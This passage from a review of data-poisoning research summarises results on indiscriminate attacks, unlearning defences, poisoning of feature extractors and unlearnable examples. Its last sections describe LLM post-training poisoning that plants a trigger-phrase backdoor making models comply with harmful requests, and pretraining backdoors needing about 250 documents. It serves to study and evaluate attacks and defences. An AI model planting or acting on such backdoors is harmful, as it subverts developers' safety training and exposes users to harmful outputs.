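The size of the permitted region matters a great deal for GC. In the main MNIST results, the poisoned inputs could take values outside the range of real pixels. An ordinary image file can't store such values, so someone planting pictures on the web could not use them. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested a clipped version, which forces each input back into the range of the clean data. The table shows accuracy drops on MNIST at a ratio of 3%, with and without Sever, the defence that removes points with outlying gradients. (The unclipped logistic regression figure is 22.79 here and 22.97 in the main results.)

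| Model | Unclipped | Unclipped, after Sever | Clipped | Clipped, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |

Clipping halves the damage to logistic regression and reduces it by somewhat less than half for the networks. It also makes the poison harder to remove. Sever undoes over 40% of the unclipped damage on each model but only 14% to 30% of the clipped damage. Even with clipping and Sever, GC lowers each model's accuracy more than TGDA did with no defence. Sever helps less as the amount of poison increases. At a ratio of 10%, it reduces logistic regression's accuracy drop from unclipped poison only from 63.83 points to 59.79.

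Lu and colleagues also tried Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote, so a poisoned example can corrupt only one vote. At a ratio of 0.8%, GC lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 8.25 points. With 3,000 parts, the defence recovered 4.04 of those points. But dividing MNIST's 60,000 images into 3,000 parts leaves each classifier with at most 20 images, too few for many tasks.

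GC and TGDA assume equally well-informed attackers. Letting the attacker replace clean examples, rather than only add poisoned ones, made little difference. On the convolutional network, for example, it raised the accuracy drop from 9.55 points to 9.62, though Lu and colleagues chose the examples to replace at random.

### Removing the poison after training

A developer who finds the poison after training can delete it and train again from scratch, but retraining a large model is expensive. Machine unlearning methods try to get nearly the same result by adjusting the trained model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these methods against several attacks, including GC. Lu and Kamath are co-authors of the paper, but Yu is not.

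The test favoured the defender, since each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. For the GC experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 750, 1,000 or 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, aiming the poison at a GradPC target, and trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They set no bound on the changes to the images, and concede that such attacks may not be realistic. Making the poison took about a week, compared with half an hour for a targeted attack.

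The table shows test accuracy before unlearning and after ten epochs of two of the methods. Retraining without the poison gave 89.24%.

| Poisoned images | Before unlearning | Continued training | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67 | 87.71 | 85.48 |
| 1,000 | 77.20 | 87.57 | 85.45 |
| 1,250 | 69.62 | 86.69 | 84.15 |

Continued training, which is ordinary gradient descent on the remaining clean data, recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB trains a new network to imitate the poisoned one on clean examples and to differ from it on poisoned ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against indiscriminate poisoning, but by their own figures it recovered between half and three-quarters of the loss. Other methods did fail. Retraining only the last three layers reduced accuracy to 49.90% with 750 poisoned images, and gradient ascent on the poisoned examples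 reduced it to 10%, the level of random guessing.

The paper's title therefore fits GC less well than it fits the other attacks in the study. Continued training typically failed against targeted poison, and it also failed to remove the traces of Gaussian poison. Gaussian poison is random noise that barely affects accuracy but lets an auditor check whether a model still depends on the deleted examples.

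Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that the gradients of clean data can't reverse. They tested both ideas on linear models, but the second fits poorly with how much of GC's damage clean data alone repaired. The likely reason is that GC's bad weights are a resting point only while the poison cancels the clean gradient, so once the poison is gone, ordinary training moves the model away from them.

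Other studies also found that unlearning partly repairs poisoned models. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), several methods reduced the effect of flipped labels, but none removed it completely. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on flipped labels and backdoors, and found that success varied widely with the type of attack and its setting. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, had better results against backdoors with a method based on selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the poisoned examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues could not get the original dampening method to work on their own poisons, and attribute the difference to the more adversarial design of their attacks.

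A developer rarely knows which training examples are poisoned. Schoepf and Foster point out that even retraining from scratch fails against a backdoor if some of the poisoned examples remain in the data. In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) try to find the poison by taking one test example that the model gets wrong because of the attack, altering it, and flagging the training points whose estimated influence on it drops sharply. They tested this on backdoor and targeted attacks. Choosing a starting example would be harder after an indiscriminate attack, because the developer sees only that the model makes more mistakes, not which ones the poison caused.

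## The 2024 attack on pre-trained features, and the work that followed

The 2022 and 2023 attacks mainly targeted networks trained from scratch, which requires a lot of labelled data. Many developers instead start from a feature extractor, a network already trained to turn an image into a vector of numbers called features. They freeze its weights and train only a linear head, a single layer that predicts the label from the features. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker can do by poisoning only the head's training data when the extractor is trustworthy.

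Lu and colleagues used extractors trained by contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. They tested two cases, both with CIFAR-10 as the labelled data for the head. In the same-dataset case, the extractor was a ResNet-18 also trained on CIFAR-10, and the clean model's accuracy was 89.71%. In the transfer case, the extractor was a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection, and the clean accuracy was 93.03%.

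The attack assumes the attacker knows as much as in the earlier papers, but knowledge of the model is more plausible here because many developers use the same public extractors. Lu and colleagues downloaded the ResNet-50 weights themselves.

### Gradient Canceling through a frozen extractor

Lu and colleagues first adapted Gradient Canceling (GC), their 2023 attack, by choosing target parameters for the head alone. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, or 1,500 images, GC lowered accuracy by 29.54 points in the same-dataset case and 39.35 in the transfer case. At the same ratio, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch had fallen by 13.73 points.

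But the poisoned images looked like pure noise. Their values were about 100 times larger than those of clean images in the same-dataset case and 290 times larger in the transfer case, so a simple range check would catch them. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the normal range and penalized distance from the clean starting image, the drops shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points.

Lu and colleagues conclude that realistic poison is much harder to make for a frozen extractor than for a network trained from scratch, where constraints had reduced the attack's effect by only about 10 points. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the 2023 attack only clipped the poison's values and did not penalize poison for looking unlike a clean image.

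### Three stages

To make the constrained problem easier, Lu and colleagues split it into three stages:

1. Choose a bad head. GradPC overwrites the weights of the head only.
2. Find poisoned features. GC treats the clean images' features as the training set and looks for feature vectors that would make training settle on the bad head.
3. Find images that produce those features and still look normal.

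The first two stages work almost perfectly. The bad head lowers accuracy by 36.71 points in the same-dataset case, and adding 3% poisoned features to the training set lowers it by 36.61. One reason is that training a linear head is a convex problem, unlike training a whole network. The poisoned features are also only about four times larger than normal ones. But the developer computes the features from images, so an attacker can't insert them directly.

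Lu and colleagues tried two methods for the third stage. The first, decoder inversion, trains another network to turn features back into images. A plain decoder produced poor images, perhaps because contrastive learning does not preserve the detail needed to rebuild them. Adding skip connections, which pass intermediate results from a clean image to the decoder, made the images sharp, but the output then depended mostly on the clean image and little on the poisoned features.

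The second method, feature matching, adjusts the image directly. For a poisoned feature vector z, a clean starting image x₀ and the extractor f, it looks for the image x that minimizes

(γ/2)‖f(x) − z‖² + (β/2)‖x − x₀‖².

The first term pulls the image's features towards z, and the second keeps the image close to x₀. A smaller β lets the attacker change the image more. The idea comes from a 2018 targeted attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which made a poisoned image's features match those of one chosen test image. Lu and colleagues start from the training image whose features are closest to z, which speeds up the search and gives a better match.

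The table shows accuracy drops on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 3%. Feature matching uses β = 0.25.

| Attack | Same dataset | Transfer from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| TGDA, unconstrained | 4.28 | 5.19 |
| TGDA, constrained | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| GC, unconstrained | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| GC, constrained | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |
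| Feature matching, outliers removed | – | 7.21 |

Feature matching does more than twice as much damage as constrained GC in the same-dataset case, but only about a sixth of the damage the poisoned features could do. Reducing β to 0.05 raises the drop to 14.37 points, but also produces visible noise and values 5.5 times the normal range.

The 21.53-point drop in the transfer case is misleading because about two-thirds of it came from 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images, which had abnormally large values. Removing them cut the drop to 7.21 points. With β = 0.1, removing 274 outliers cut the drop from 33.45 points to 6.65.

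### Why the last stage is hard

Lu and colleagues find the difficulty of the third stage surprising, because other research has shown that a tiny change to an image can change a network's features dramatically, which suggests that an attacker should be able to steer them. But making the features match a particular vector is harder than just changing them. The same-dataset extractor produces 512 numbers per image, and the attacker has to get all of them nearly right. There may also be no normal-looking image that produces the desired features, because the second stage chooses them without checking that such an image exists.

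Some of the difficulty may come from the method. The algorithm can alternate between adjusting the features and adjusting the images, but the experiments ran only one round, so the attack never revised the features to make them easier to produce. Feature matching also gives each poisoned point the label of its new starting image. Since an example's gradient depends on its label, this may undo some of the cancellation that the second stage achieved.

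Every attack did more damage in the transfer case, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the change of dataset makes the head more vulnerable. The two cases also differ in the size of the extractor, the number of features and the method of pre-training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. They also applied the ImageNet extractor to medical images of lymph-node tissue, which differ much more from its original data. Feature matching then lowered accuracy by 15.33 points after outlier removal, compared with 6.69 on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. That fits their explanation, but the medical task had only two classes and 5,000 training images, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-100.

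### Unlearnable examples and pre-trained models

The same paper tests unlearnable examples made with a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2021. The method adds a little noise to every image so that the noise reveals the label. A model can then get a low training loss by learning the noise and ignoring the picture. The table shows how far this lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

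| Training | ResNet-18, same dataset | ResNet-50, transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, from a random start | 74.84 | 75.53 |
| All weights, from a pre-trained start | 26.43 | 29.04 |
| Linear head only, extractor frozen | 7.55 | 7.88 |

The first row comes from Huang and colleagues' experiments, but the differences are far too large for a change of set-up to explain. A model that already has useful features relies less on the shortcut. Lu and colleagues suggest that adding a fixed encoder could be a natural defence against unlearnable examples.

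This is bad news for an owner trying to protect data, since anyone can download an extractor. The transfer column is more relevant because the extractor in the same-dataset case had learned from the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which someone facing protected data would not have. Another group, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), also found in *When Priors Backfire* that pre-training lets a model get around the shortcuts in unlearnable examples.

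Yu and the same collaborators then found a way to remove the protection. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) relies on some protection tools being open to anyone. Someone who has a few unprotected images from the same source as a protected dataset can run them through the tool and collect before-and-after pairs. A generative model trained on those pairs learns to reverse the protection and can then clean the dataset.

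Wang and colleagues tested nine protection methods on CIFAR-10, where a model trained on unprotected data reached 94.01% accuracy. Protection reduced this to between 9.51% and 23.79%, and BridgePure, using 4,000 pairs, restored it to between 92.91% and 93.93%. For Huang and colleagues' method, 500 pairs were enough to reach 93.64%. These are the best results from four settings for each method, which Wang and colleagues present as a worst case for the data's owner. The attack needs some unprotected images, and Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services could check who owns the data.

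### Hiding a copyrighted image

Yu also co-wrote a paper that uses feature matching for a different purpose. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed how someone could train an image generator on a copyrighted picture without the picture visibly appearing in the training set. The attack is meant to hide copying rather than make the model worse, so it isn't indiscriminate.

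A fixed encoder compresses the images that a latent diffusion model learns from. Lu and colleagues altered an innocent-looking image until its compressed version closely matched that of a copyrighted image. They then gave three or four of these altered images, or disguises, to textual inversion, a tool that teaches an existing generator a new concept from a few pictures. With only the disguises as training data, the generator could produce images resembling the hidden original, such as Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, which stood in for a copyrighted work.

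The matching problem is easier here in one respect: the attacker targets the compressed version of a real image, so at least one image is certain to produce it, whereas in the classifier attack there may be no image that produces the poisoned features. To detect disguises, Lu and colleagues propose searching for training images whose compressed versions resemble a copyrighted work's, then passing those images through the encoder and decoder and inspecting the output.

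### Which test examples are hard to target

Xu and colleagues, including Yu, turned to targeted attacks in a study released in September 2025 as *Not All Samples Are Equal* and retitled in May 2026. They argue that the average success rate over randomly chosen targets, which researchers usually report, hides large differences between targets.

They began with 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes and tried to make a ResNet-18 misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes in turn, by poisoning 1% of the training set. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely between attacks. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

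To predict which targets are hard to poison without running an attack, Xu and colleagues train clean models from many random starts and score each test image by how often the models classify it correctly during training. Images the models get right early and consistently should be harder to poison. Among aeroplane images, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

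The score is much better at separating these extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen images from one class, its correlation with success was only −0.144 for the main attack, though it was −0.511 for another. The score failed on TinyImageNet. In one test there, attacks succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-scoring images and 25.0% on low-scoring ones, the opposite of the prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

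Xu and colleagues also reused τ, the 2023 threshold for how much poison a target model requires. They moved a clean model's weights just far enough to change the prediction on the chosen image, then computed τ for the resulting weights. For each true class, they compared the wrong class that was easiest to induce with the hardest. The average τ was higher for the harder one in eight of the ten true classes, as expected, but the values varied so much between images that τ is a rough guide at best.

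The average thresholds lie between 0.0004 and 0.0034, or at most 34 poisoned examples for every 10,000 clean ones. The proven threshold for the ruined ResNet-18 that the 2023 paper used as a target on the same dataset was about 0.33, roughly 100 times the highest of these averages. Changing one prediction leaves the model almost as good as before on the clean data, so the poison has much less of the clean gradient to cancel.

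### Poisoning language models in stages

Since moving to Ottawa, Lu has extended this research to large language models. Lu and Kamath, but not Yu, co-wrote *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The attacker tries to plant a backdoor so that the model complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, but otherwise refuses them as usual.

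Developers usually train a language model further after its initial training on a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs directly. An older approach first trains a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then uses the PPO algorithm to train the language model towards higher rewards. The data for each stage may come from different outside sources, so a different attacker could poison each stage.

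Sanderson and colleagues tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced its success rate to almost zero with every method they used. A developer who tested only for fine-tuning poison would conclude that preference training had removed the threat.

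When the preference data also contained poison, the backdoor returned. On the smallest model, up to 4% poison in fine-tuning alone had no effect after clean DPO, while 1.5% in DPO alone gave a success rate of 92.8%. Splitting the poison, with 0.5% in fine-tuning and 1% in DPO, gave 100%. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone achieved almost nothing, and poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the false reassurance that comes from testing each stage separately.

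The evidence that splitting the poison helps is weaker than the evidence that the backdoor returns. The 1.5% total adds percentages of two different datasets, so the attacks being compared may not use the same number of poisoned examples. How the poison is divided also matters, since poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data and 0.5% of the DPO data, a larger total, succeeded only 60.8% of the time. In a three-stage test, a clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed the first backdoor, and poisoning the reward model did not bring it back.

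### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Other groups have poisoned a far smaller share of the data, but in the initial training stage. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that when 0.1% of that data was poisoned, three of their four attacks still had measurable effects after later training on clean data. The simplest attack, which makes the model produce gibberish when it encounters a trigger, persisted with only 0.001% poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) then found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. About 250 documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

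If the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, the required ratio of poison to clean data falls as the dataset grows. In the 2023 paper, τ is a fixed ratio, so ten times as much clean data requires ten times as much poison. These results are compatible because τ depends on the target model. The 2023 targets were models that do badly on ordinary inputs, so the poison had to offset the influence of all the clean data.

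A backdoored model can fit the clean data about as well as a normal one, because the trigger hardly ever appears in that data. The clean gradient at its weights is therefore close to zero, so the required ratio can also be close to zero. The reachability equation doesn't explain why the number should be about 250. That number probably depends on how quickly a model learns to link the trigger to the response.

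The proof behind τ concerns a classifier trained to a point of zero gradient, whereas developers usually stop training a large language model before it reaches such a point. Neither language-model study tested an indiscriminate attack.
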